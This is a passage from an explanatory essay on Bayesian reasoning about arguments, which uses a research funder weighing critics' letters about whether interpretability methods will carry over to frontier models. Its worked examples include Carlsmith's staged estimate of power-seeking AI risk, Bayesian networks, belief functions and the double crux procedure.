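The same formula gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. Suppose a reliable critic is always right, an unreliable one guesses at random, and the funder gives this critic a 60% chance of being reliable. The critic then reports that the methods won't carry over. If the report is correct, the funder had a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% chance of hearing it. If it is wrong, only an unreliable critic would have made it, so the chance was 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The likelihood ratio for H is 0.25, which takes H from 40% to 14%. While the funder relies on the critic's word, no letter from this critic can lower H below 14%, however conclusive it sounds. But an argument, unlike a bare assertion, can be checked, and the limit doesn't apply to any step the funder can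 verify without the critic.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues and rated how convinced the other speaker should be. In one dialogue, Dave says a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty, depending on the version, found no side effects. He says he read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Better evidence and better sources both raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the theory predicts.

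In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink works, before and after reading an argument for it from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only when the argument was middling. Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with the theory, because a higher likelihood ratio matters most when belief is in the middle of its range. But the ratings were too coarse to calculate the likelihood ratios people were using.

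*Rational argument, rational inference* reviews a stricter test that Harris, Hsu and Madsen ran in 2012. Participants judged how convincing they found arguments such as "this policy is bad, because Hitler had the same policy". They then estimated what proportion of good policies, and what proportion of bad ones, Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions calculated from these estimates with Bayes' rule accounted for 92% of the variation in average convincingness across five topics. This is good evidence that people's judgements of an argument agree with their own likelihoods, at least on average, but it is no evidence that those likelihoods are right. The funder's 60% and 80% could still be badly wrong.

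In older experiments, people seemed to change their estimates by less than Bayes' rule required. Participants typically watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and judged which of several bags it was. Hahn and colleagues suggest that some participants may have doubted the experimenter, and with reason, since experimenters in these studies typically fixed the supposedly random draws in advance. A funder who is reluctant to move as far as the calculation implies may also be discounting for something real. If so, it's better to identify it and include it in the calculation than to lower the result by a few points at the end.

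### When the argument fails

Suppose the funder is fairly sure that the critic's premises are false. It would be tempting to reason that if the premises held, the methods would fail, but they don't hold, so the methods will carry over. Logicians call this *denying the antecedent*, and it is a fallacy because the methods could fail for some other reason. In the premise route, it amounts to replacing the 45% with 100%:

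0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73.

A letter arguing against H would then have raised the probability of H from 40% to 73%. Few people would do this on purpose, but someone who has just won an argument with a critic may well feel that the claim the critic attacked is now secure. *Rational argument, rational inference* gives a formula for how strongly the fallacious inference supports its conclusion. With the funder's numbers, the formula gives 45%, so even a complete refutation of the letter would raise H by only five percentage points.

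A weak argument can be evidence for the other side if the funder had reason to expect a strong one. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter that describes a university applicant only as punctual and polite. Both are good qualities, but readers think less of the applicant because a referee with anything better to report would have reported it. Suppose the funder hired an able critic to spend a month attacking H and got back only a poor argument. On the figures above, this would happen 40% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of H rises to 57%. This inference depends on the month of effort, and a poor argument that someone produced in ten minutes should leave that probability almost unchanged.

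### Long chains of premises

The critic's argument has two stated premises, but many arguments have five or more, and multiplying that many probabilities gives a small number even when each one is fairly high. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles that Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance less than 2%. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the rest, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, used this case to argue against multiplying probabilities in this way in general, a method he says he has never used.

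Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people fail to multiply *conditional* probabilities, where the probability of each stage assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver imagined the later primaries with his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined them as someone who had just watched Trump win the early ones.

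Dependence between premises can greatly change the probability that they all hold. Suppose an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 70%. If they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.7^6, or 12%. Now suppose they are linked only by whether large models are radically different from small ones, which has a probability of 50%. If large models are radically different, each premise is 95% likely. If they aren't, each is 45% likely. Each premise still has an overall probability of 70%, but the probability that all six hold is now 37%. Someone who learned that the first five were true should give the sixth a probability of 94%.

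Another complaint is that many people would hesitate to write down 94%. The Alignment Forum's page on the *multiple stage fallacy* argues that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to it. In late March 2016, for example, a 75% chance that Trump would win the nomination meant roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Someone who refuses to go above about 70% at any stage, because higher figures can sound reckless, can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages. There may also be ways to reach the conclusion without going through every stage.

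The dispute has centred on AI because of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated the risk that AI systems which seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build the relevant kind of AI system | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
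| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This will end in humanity losing power permanently | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would raise it to 12%, so modest errors in the same direction can more than double the result. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

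Carlsmith did use conditional probabilities, and his defenders point out that multiplying them is mathematically correct. They also doubt that alternative routes add much in his case, since it's hard to describe a catastrophe of this kind in which most of the premises are false. The harder problem is whether anybody can condition properly. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control will probably give low figures for several of these premises. To estimate the fifth, they have to imagine being wrong about the third and fourth, then ask what else they would be wrong about. Most people just picture the same world with two facts changed. That is a good reason to distrust the figures for late stages, but it doesn't show that staged estimates are always too low. The evidence for a general bias consists mostly of examples like Silver's, which aren't a random sample.

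Splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look unlikely, so the funder may underrate either H or the critic's objection, depending on which argument is split. A funder who would rather not cancel any grants could find it convenient to split the critic's case. A simple check is to estimate the probability of the last premise assuming all the others are true, then compare the product of the premises' probabilities with a direct guess at the probability that they are all true.

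### How the letter reached the funder

The evidence route assumed that one critic went looking and reported the result, but arguments often reach people in other ways. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) presents a model of political claims in which an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source makes whatever claim suits its side. Because the fully biased source would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change anyone's mind. The model also implies that a claim counts for more when it goes against the source's own interests, so the critic's letter would be stronger evidence if it came from a small-model researcher who stood to lose a grant. In two studies, Young and de‐Wit asked people what a fictional citizen should believe after hearing a source comment on a government policy, and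 they report that the model predicted the answers well.

An argument differs from a bare claim, though. A critic who wants the money for a rival programme will certainly write *something*, but wanting H to be false doesn't supply a good argument against it. So the funder should ask how easily the critic could have found one this good if H were true. The answer also depends on how many other people were looking. Here are three versions of the story:

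| How the letter came about | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | H becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic looked and reported the result | 60% | 80% | 33.3% |
| The same, but with an even chance that the critic could have built an equally good case whatever the truth | 80% | 90% | 37.2% |
| Five critics looked separately, and the funder hears only that at least one succeeded | 99.0% | 99.97% | 39.8% |

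The funder could receive the same letter in all three cases. In the last case, the letter is almost no evidence against H, because one of the five people looking was nearly certain to find a good argument even if H is true. Knowing how many of the five succeeded would be much more informative. Combining several arguments also raises problems, mainly because they may share premises. A popular research direction with many rivals will attract good objections whether or not it deserves them, and an obscure one may attract none. So a funder who has heard only from critics could pay someone to write the best case for H before changing their view much.

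### Mistakes nobody has noticed

The critic's reasoning, or the funder's, may contain an error that neither of them has spotted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in reports on possible catastrophes. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The probability that a reader should use is

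P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from that possibility.

The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues advise estimating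 separately the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Checking only the calculations would miss flaws in the theory or the model.

The chance of a hidden flaw matters much less when an argument leaves H in the middle of the range. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would make the letter worthless and return H to 40%. H is then 0.8 × 34.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 35.6%, about one point higher than before. If the critic had instead claimed to prove that the methods have only a 0.1% chance of carrying over, the same 20% chance of a flaw would put H at about 8%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the proof is wrong. So the funder should be wary of any argument that seems to take H close to 0% or 100%, but needn't worry much about hidden flaws when an argument moves it by a few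 points. The funder should also avoid making this correction twice, since the 10% for H when both premises hold may already include some doubt about the critic's reasoning.

### Asking a language model

A funder could also give the letter to a language model and ask for a new probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how models respond to a single new sentence, using 240 everyday scenes from image captions. Each scene came with a statement about it, one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. Jhang asked 15 configurations (each a model with particular settings) for the statement's probability with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations. The models included OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and some small models that run on a single machine.

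On average, all 15 moved in the right direction, by between 16 and 29 percentage points. But depending on the configuration, between 5% and 25% of the sentences moved the probability the wrong way, though many of these shifts were small. When Jhang asked each of the two small models in the main experiment the same question twice, the answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average, compared with about 2 points for gpt-6.1-sol. The critic's letter moved H by only 5 to 7 points, so a single answer from a small model would be useless for judging the letter.

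Jhang also changed the introduction to the new sentence from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that", and the average movement shrank by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Some discount for hearsay makes sense, but Jhang found that in the seven configurations compared most closely, the models also moved in the wrong direction more often, which simple discounting would not explain. In one scene about college football players, a model cut the probability of a statement from 80% to 0% on learning that the players were all ten years old, but raised it to 100% when someone merely said that they were. The model may have found the remark too absurd to believe, but that doesn't explain why the probability rose above 80%.

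These results don't show whether the models moved far enough, because the people who wrote the sentences labelled only their direction. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of an update, but other researchers have tried to assess it. Jhang describes a test by Yuan and colleagues that compared models' forecasts before and after a news story with those of the forecasting site Metaculus. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the models tend to move too little, though their main text doesn't directly compare the sizes of the movements. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), 45 people read conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, and they generally found the changes of belief reasonable in direction and size. This is weak evidence, because the readers had no correct answer to compare the changes with. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model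 Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses games in which the correct update can be calculated from Bayes' rule. The larger models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, and the deviations persisted even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

There is also a correct size for an update when the evidence is a simple count. Someone who starts with no idea how a coin is weighted and sees one head in two tosses should expect heads next time with probability 50%, and so should someone who sees twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses this difference to test whether a model's belief has the right firmness as well as the right value. Models received 64 observations either as a record or as a summary of the counts, which should make no difference.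 The researchers matched the two cases so that the models' estimates were equal, then supplied the same sixteen new observations. In five of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far in one case as in the other. The largest models in the study came no closer to the correct result.

The probability a strong model states seems to reflect something stable. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers can infer a model's underlying belief from its answers to many related questions, and for the best models a single stated probability has over 90% of the predictive value of that inferred belief. For weak models it has much less. But a model can report its belief accurately and still have changed that belief too much or too little in response to an argument.

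For the critic's letter, it would be safer to ask a strong model for the inputs than for the final answer. The funder could ask for the probability of P1, of P2 if P1 is true, and of H in each case, ask each question several times in the same words, and do the multiplication separately. The inputs may still be wrong, but the funder can compare each one with what its own staff believe, which it couldn't do if it had only the final figure of 34.5%.

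## Using a Bayesian network when arguments share premises

While the funder is still deciding what to make of the critic's letter, a second letter arrives from somebody else. It has the same form:

- **P1:** frontier models represent concepts differently from small models.
- **P4:** the tests that tell researchers whether a method has worked depend on the small models' way of representing concepts.
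- So researchers won't get the methods working on frontier models, and the methods will not carry over.

The first letter lowered the probability of H from 40% to 34.5% by the premise route. The second letter's argument adds a new premise, P4, but overlaps with the first because both depend on P1.

Suppose the funder gives P4 a probability of 50% if P1 is true, whether or not P2 is true. An argument holds if both its premises are true, and H has a probability of 10% if either argument holds and 45% if neither does. P1 has a probability of 60%. If it is true, there is a three in four chance that at least one of P2 and P4 is true as well. So at least one argument holds with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and

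probability of H = 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2925.

| How the funder treats the second letter | Chance that at least one argument holds | H |
|---|---|---|
| As a mere repeat of the first | 30% | 34.5% |
| As a new argument that shares P1 | 45% | 29.25% |
| As wholly independent of the first | 51% | 27.15% |

The last row is wrong because it treats P1 as two independent premises, as if frontier models could differ from small ones in one letter but not in the other.

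### Turning the map into a network

The funder can do this by hand with two letters. A Bayesian network can do it for larger sets of claims, using arrows between the claims and a table of probabilities for each one.

The builder starts by choosing *variables* and the *states* each can take. The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility. A variable covers both a claim and its denial, which an argument map puts in separate boxes. For example, the reply that frontier models represent concepts just as small ones do gets its own box in the map, but in the network it is the "false" state of P1.

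The funder then draws an arrow to each variable from every variable that its probability directly depends on, so H gets arrows from P1, P2 and P4. The funder sees no reason why P2 or P4 should be more likely if P1 is true, and leaves out any arrows between the premises. This also assumes that P2 and P4 are independent of each other. If the same people designed the methods and the tests around the same idea, P2 and P4 will tend to be true together. In the extreme case where each is true whenever the other is, the second letter really is a repeat and the probability of H is 34.5%. If instead exactly one of them is true in every case, the probability of H is 24%.

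Each variable then needs a *conditional probability table*, which gives its probability for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Three true-or-false premises make eight combinations, which the funder can group like this:

| P1 | P2 and P4 | Chance of this case | H in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | At least one true | 45% | 10% |
| True | Both false | 15% | 45% |
| False | Any | 40% | 45% |

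The number of combinations doubles with each extra arrow pointing to a claim, so a claim with ten arrows has 1,024 combinations. Builders usually avoid this by adding intermediate variables, such as "at least one argument holds".

The funder can now enter evidence. Suppose a laboratory compares the two kinds of model and finds few matching features, a result the funder would expect 80% of the time if P1 is true and 40% of the time if it is false. P1 then rises to 75%, which strengthens both arguments and lowers H to 25.3%. If the laboratory had shown that P1 was false, both arguments would have failed and H would have returned to 45%. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) calls reasoning from causes to effects forward inference and reasoning from effects to causes backward inference. The funder reasons backward from the laboratory's result to P1, then forward from P1 to H.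 Backward inference can also start from H. If three years pass and the methods have not carried over, P1 rises from 60% to 69%, and P2 and P4 each rise from 50% to 54%.

The last step is to change the inputs one at a time and see how far the answer moves.

| Input | H if the input is ten points lower | H if it is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (60%) | 31.9% | 26.6% |
| P2 or P4 (50%) | 30.3% | 28.2% |
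| H if either argument holds (10%) | 24.8% | 33.8% |
| H if neither holds (45%) | 23.8% | 34.8% |

A ten-point error in the 45% changes the probability of H by 5.5 points, while treating the letters as independent changed it by only 2.1. The 45% is also open to question, because the funder originally set it above 40% on the grounds that one threat to H was gone, and two are gone when neither argument holds. With only two letters, the funder would gain more from reconsidering the 45% than from refining the diagram.

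### Why the arrows differ

An argument map and a Bayesian network can look alike, but a line copied from one to the other may need to be reversed. The lines in a map run from reasons to the claims they support, while people who build networks usually draw arrows from causes to effects. For example, smoke is a reason to believe that there is a fire, so the map has a line from smoke to fire, but the network has an arrow from fire to smoke because fire causes smoke.

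*Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a procedure. The mapper labels every line of support as causal or evidential, then keeps the direction of the causal lines in the network and reverses the evidential ones. In the funder's case, the lines from the premises to the conclusion are causal, since a difference in representation would make the methods fail. The laboratory's comparison is evidence for P1, so its arrow runs from P1 to the result. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) describes a program that builds networks from arguments in Toulmin's scheme. That program also needs causal information as well as the grounds and the claim.

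Copying the lines can produce nonsense. Wieten and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A smoke machine causes smoke, and smoke is evidence of fire, so anyone who follows the lines will conclude that a smoke machine is evidence of fire. In a network, the fire and the machine each have an arrow pointing to the smoke. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance of being present, either one always produces smoke, and nothing else does. Seeing smoke raises the probability of fire from 10% to 53%. Then finding a smoke machine lowers it back to 10%.

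This drop is known as *explaining away*. Once we observe the common effect of two independent possible causes, evidence for one cause lowers the probability of the other. This also happens in the funder's network, though only slightly. If we learn that the methods fail and then that P1 and P2 are both true, the first letter accounts for the failure and the probability of P4 drops from 54% to 50%.

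Whether one cause explains another away depends on the probability table. It happens when

P(effect if both) × P(effect if neither) < P(effect if only the first) × P(effect if only the second).

For the smoke this is 1 × 0 < 1 × 1. Wieten and colleagues contrast this with a burglary that has an 80% chance of happening if the suspect has both a motive and an opportunity, and no chance otherwise. Here the two sides are 0.8 × 0 and 0 × 0, which are equal, so once we know the suspect did it, learning about the motive does not make the opportunity any less likely. The mapper's decision about whether premises form one reason or two therefore helps fill in the table.

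Even a carefully labelled map does not fully determine the network. Bex and Renooij, in *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network*, explain that arrows have meaning only in combination, because together they determine which variables are independent of which, given what is already known. Different networks can represent the same probabilities, so a judge's argument and a forensic specialist's network can look quite different even when the two people agree. Bex and Renooij therefore also use arguments to check networks. In their example, a laboratory has matched a suspect's shoes to footprints at the scene of a burglary, but may have mixed up its samples. In the specialist's network, once the match is entered, the possible mix-up has no effect on the probability that the suspect left the footprints. According to the judge's argument, it should have an effect, so the network needs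 correcting. As in the smoke example, the suspect leaving the footprints and the mix-up are both possible causes of the match, so each needs an arrow pointing to it.

### Two reports from one source

Dependence between pieces of evidence can matter much more than it did for the two letters. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge is closed. The local radio announces a closure 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 10% of the time when it is open, so an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9. A neighbour who heard the radio tells the driver that the bridge is closed, which raises the probability to 50%. Then a second neighbour tells the driver the same thing.

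The probability would rise to 90% if the second neighbour had heard the news from an equally reliable, unconnected source, but it stays at 50% if both neighbours are accurately repeating the same bulletin. A network shows the shared source with one arrow from the bridge to the bulletin and one from the bulletin to each neighbour. The funder should look for the same pattern when several critics cite the same experiment in support of P1.

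### Where the numbers come from

People find this kind of overlap hard to handle in their heads. Carr (2008), in *Investigating the applicability of Bayesian networks to the analysis of military intelligence*, asked serving military officers for probabilities in invented and historical cases, including the signs that preceded the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. She collected each officer's judgements one at a time, combined them in a network, and compared the results with the officer's direct estimates based on many pieces of information. As evidence accumulated, the officers failed to handle the dependencies between items correctly.

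"Correctly" here means matching a network filled with the officer's own numbers. The comparison therefore shows that people's judgements were inconsistent with one another, which is a good reason to calculate the combination rather than guess it. It does not show that the network's answer was closer to the truth, because the numbers put into it could be bad.

Carr also compared ways of asking, and found that when people ranked sources of information by importance, their rankings did not correlate well with those implied by their own one-at-a-time judgements. She advises using likelihood ratios only with people who regularly work with ratios or uncertain information. People had the least trouble with conditional probabilities, so the funder should ask a colleague "if P1 and P2 are both true, how likely is it that the methods carry over?" rather than "which of these premises matters most?"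 or "how many times more likely is this letter if H is false?" The evidence route already gets its likelihood ratio from two conditional-probability questions.

Experts can also disagree about what belongs in the network before anyone assigns probabilities. Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation*, describe a dispute at the Netherlands Forensic Institute over a network for identifying which fingers left two marks at a crime scene. One expert included a variable for the hand, because police records showed that the two hands did not leave marks equally often. Another wanted to remove it, because knowing the finger means knowing the hand, so the finger variables already contained the information. Both had a point, but a reader who saw only the finished diagram would not know about the dispute. Wieten and colleagues recommend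 recording the reasons for and against each choice as arguments. For the funder, the most important choice to explain is the absence of an arrow between P2 and P4.

### Ignorance and belief functions

The funder gave both P2 and P4 a probability of 50%. For P2 that might reflect good evidence on both sides, and for P4 it might mean that nobody has looked for evidence. The network treats the two numbers identically. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that this is a serious fault in discussions of AI catastrophe, where ignorance matters far more than randomness. He recommends *belief functions*, also known as Dempster-Shafer theory.

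Lohn illustrates it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four faces have one, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3. Lohn writes the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance as a triplet that adds up to one, here [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and divides the first number by the sum of the first two to get the probability.

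By this formula, a funder at [0.30, 0.70, 0] and one at [0.03, 0.07, 0.90] both give H a probability of 30%, but the second has much more to learn. Lohn applies the same idea to a study in which sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could in principle have identical Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Oddly, though, someone with only slight evidence for a claim and none against it would have to give the claim a probability of 100% under this formula.

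Combining sources is even harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and shows that the combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule used to handle conflict between them.

| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| They are confident there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
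| They are confident there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, while Yager's treats the conflict as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that the existence of several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume independent sources, and the two critics are not independent. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence, but the critics' letters share only one of their premises.

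A Bayesian can reply that probabilities already distinguish ignorance from chance by how much they change when someone learns something. Suppose each hidden face of Lohn's die has a one in three chance of having a star, whatever the others show. The probability of rolling a star is then about 33%, the same as for a die known to have two stars. But if someone turns over one of the hidden faces, the probability rises to 44% or falls to 28%, whereas inspecting the known die changes nothing. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) represents this difference explicitly by giving a range of values for each probability, with a weight on each value. The spread indicates how much new information would change the belief, and the user can replace the range with its weighted average when making a decision.

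The funder eventually has to make a decision, which means choosing a point between Belief and Plausibility, openly or otherwise. With a Belief of 17% and a Plausibility of 67%, for example, a gambler can't tell whether to take a bet at even odds. Lohn's main aim is to describe and communicate risk better. He doesn't claim that belief functions are more accurate than probabilities, and he notes that people have had more practice with probabilities. Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, agrees that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". On balance, the funder should keep probabilities in the network and borrow Lohn's two questions for each premise: how strong is the evidence for it, and how strong is the evidence against it? If there is no evidence either way, the funder should note that beside the 50%.

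### An attempt to model a whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to model the entire debate about AI catastrophe, as the funder is doing for two letters. It started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main disagreements. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the model covers analogies and general beliefs about AI, routes to highly capable machines, how quickly their abilities might grow, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, what different kinds of safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control.

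The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and let users substitute their own. The finished model would show, for example, how the value of an approach to AI safety changes if computer hardware improves faster than expected. The funder's question is very similar, but it involves four claims instead of hundreds.

The 2022 report presented the map and a first software version that could take probabilities as inputs. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes the quantified model that followed in 2023, which was much narrower and put numbers on only one argument, Carlsmith's six-premise case about power-seeking AI. Users could enter their own probabilities or use those of people who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, and could give some weight to broader considerations such as historical analogies. The paper warns against simply counting the arguments for a position,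 because their assumptions nearly always overlap. But Carlsmith's argument is a chain of premises, so calculating the probability of its conclusion takes only multiplication. The overlaps between arguments are the best reason to build a network, and the model mostly didn't quantify them.

The article describes difficulties that help explain this. Different arguments about AI risk rely on concepts that don't fit together, and experts' answers to the same question can be as far apart as 15% and 80%. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown at all, so the model had no result for them. At a workshop on the model, several participants wanted to split his third premise in two.

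Another obstacle was the expert time required. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), estimates that formalising a single argument by hand in the earlier project took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, and adds that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. Meyer was an outsider to that project, so the estimate is only a rough guide. The thesis presents a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. Automation could cut the hours, but it won't make experts agree on which variables belong in the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters as contested.

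### When a network is worth the trouble

Software can do the arithmetic, and some programs, such as BARD, also guide groups through building a network. Most of the effort goes into agreeing on the variables, arrows and probabilities, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends largely on how many arguments share premises.

Suppose the funder receives five letters that all rest on P1, each with its own second premise at 50%. The probability of H is then 24.7%, but someone who treats the letters as independent will get 15.9%. More such letters can't push it below 24%, because there is a 40% chance that P1 is false and they all fail together. An error of nine points could easily change a grant decision, while the two-point error with two letters probably wouldn't. A network is also more useful if evidence will keep arriving over several years, or if different staff members know about different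 premises and nobody can judge them all.

When the arguments share only one premise, a much simpler method gives the same answer as the network. The funder calculates the probability of H assuming P1 is true (18.75%) and again assuming it is false (45%), then weights these results by 60% and 40% to get 29.25%. Two shared premises require four such calculations and five require thirty-two, at which point building the network is easier.

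## Finding the claims that would change the estimate

Before paying anyone to check a claim, the funder can ask how much the answer would change the probability of H. The critic can help, because one fact might change both their minds. Based on the first letter alone, the funder put the probability of H at 34.5%. Suppose the critic puts it at 7%.

### Double crux

A *crux* is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, and a *double crux* does this for both people in a disagreement. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a procedure for finding double cruxes. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, sets it out in five steps, which the funder and the critic could follow like this:

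1. **Find a disagreement.** A difference in confidence is enough, so 34.5% against 7% qualifies.
2. **Make it concrete.** They define their terms and look for a specific test case. Sabien advises arguing about actions where possible, so they might discuss whether to renew one particular grant.
3. **Look for double cruxes.** Each lists the claims that would change their mind, and they compare lists. Both lists include P1, that frontier models represent concepts differently from small ones. The funder is 60% sure of it and the critic 95%.
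4. **Check that the crux is real.** Each imagines P1 settled one way and then the other, and asks whether they would really change their mind. The funder might notice that they would renew the grant either way because it trains young researchers. In that case P1 was never the crux.
5. **Repeat.** If they would still disagree with P1 settled, they look for another crux, probably P2.

The aim is for both people to accept the same if-then statements. Two people arguing about school uniforms have succeeded when they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they now know to look that up.

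The procedure only works if both people are willing to reveal their cruxes, and someone who is trying to win has a reason to hide theirs, perhaps in a long list of minor points. A commenter on Sabien's essay objects that people search their own heads for cruxes when they ought to be reading, and compares this to judging a surgeon's technique without opening a textbook.

### How far an answer would move H

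If the funder learned that P1 was true, H would fall to 27.5%, because there would still be an even chance that P2 was false. If P1 was false, H would rise to 45%. So there is a 60% chance of a 7-point fall and a 40% chance of a 10.5-point rise. On average these cancel out, as they must, because a funder who expected to end up with a lower figure should already have lowered it. Ignoring direction, the expected shift is

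0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 8.4 points.

This is the probabilistic form of a crux. P1's importance depends on how much learning whether P1 is true would change the funder's probability, and on how likely each answer is, rather than on whether it would change the funder's conclusion.

A shift of one point means more at some probabilities than at others. Going from 0.1% to 1.1% makes a disaster eleven times as likely, while going from 40% to 41% hardly matters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, therefore use logarithms. Their report comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. They call their measure the "value of information", but decision theorists use that term for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision, so *question informativeness* is a safer name. If U is the main claim and C is the possible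 crux, then

informativeness = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

K is zero when the new probability *p* equals the old probability *q*, and it grows as they move apart. The logarithms are to base 10. Forecasters are often scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and informativeness is how much a person expects that score to improve from learning the answer to C. For P1 it is 0.6 × 0.0049 + 0.4 × 0.0102, or about 0.0070.

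That number means little alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the informativeness of learning whether U itself is true. The funder's options look like this:

| What the funder learns | H becomes | Expected shift | Informativeness | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether P1 is true | 27.5% or 45% | 8.4 points | 0.0070 | 2.5% |
| Whether P2 is true | 24% or 45% | 10.5 points | 0.0107 | 3.8% |
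| The laboratory's comparison of the two kinds of model | 31.9% or 39.2% | 3.4 points | 0.0012 | 0.4% |
| Whether H is true | 0% or 100% | 45.2 points | 0.2798 | 100% |

P2 is the better claim to check if both take the same resources. The laboratory's comparison provides evidence about P1 but can give the wrong answer, so it is worth much less than knowing P1 for certain. The last column makes useful questions look unimportant. Learning P1 would produce 19% of the largest possible expected shift in points, but only 2.5% of the maximum on the logarithmic scale.

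### How far an answer would narrow a disagreement

A question can be informative for one person and do nothing to bring two people together. Rosenberg and colleagues have a separate measure for this, the "value of discrimination". It is the size of the disagreement now, minus its expected size once both people know the answer. For two people who give the main claim probabilities *a* and *b*, their measure of disagreement works out as

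D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b).

Suppose the critic would put H at 5% if P1 is true and, like the funder, at 45% if it is false.

| | Funder's H | Critic's H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 34.5% | 7% | 0.232 |
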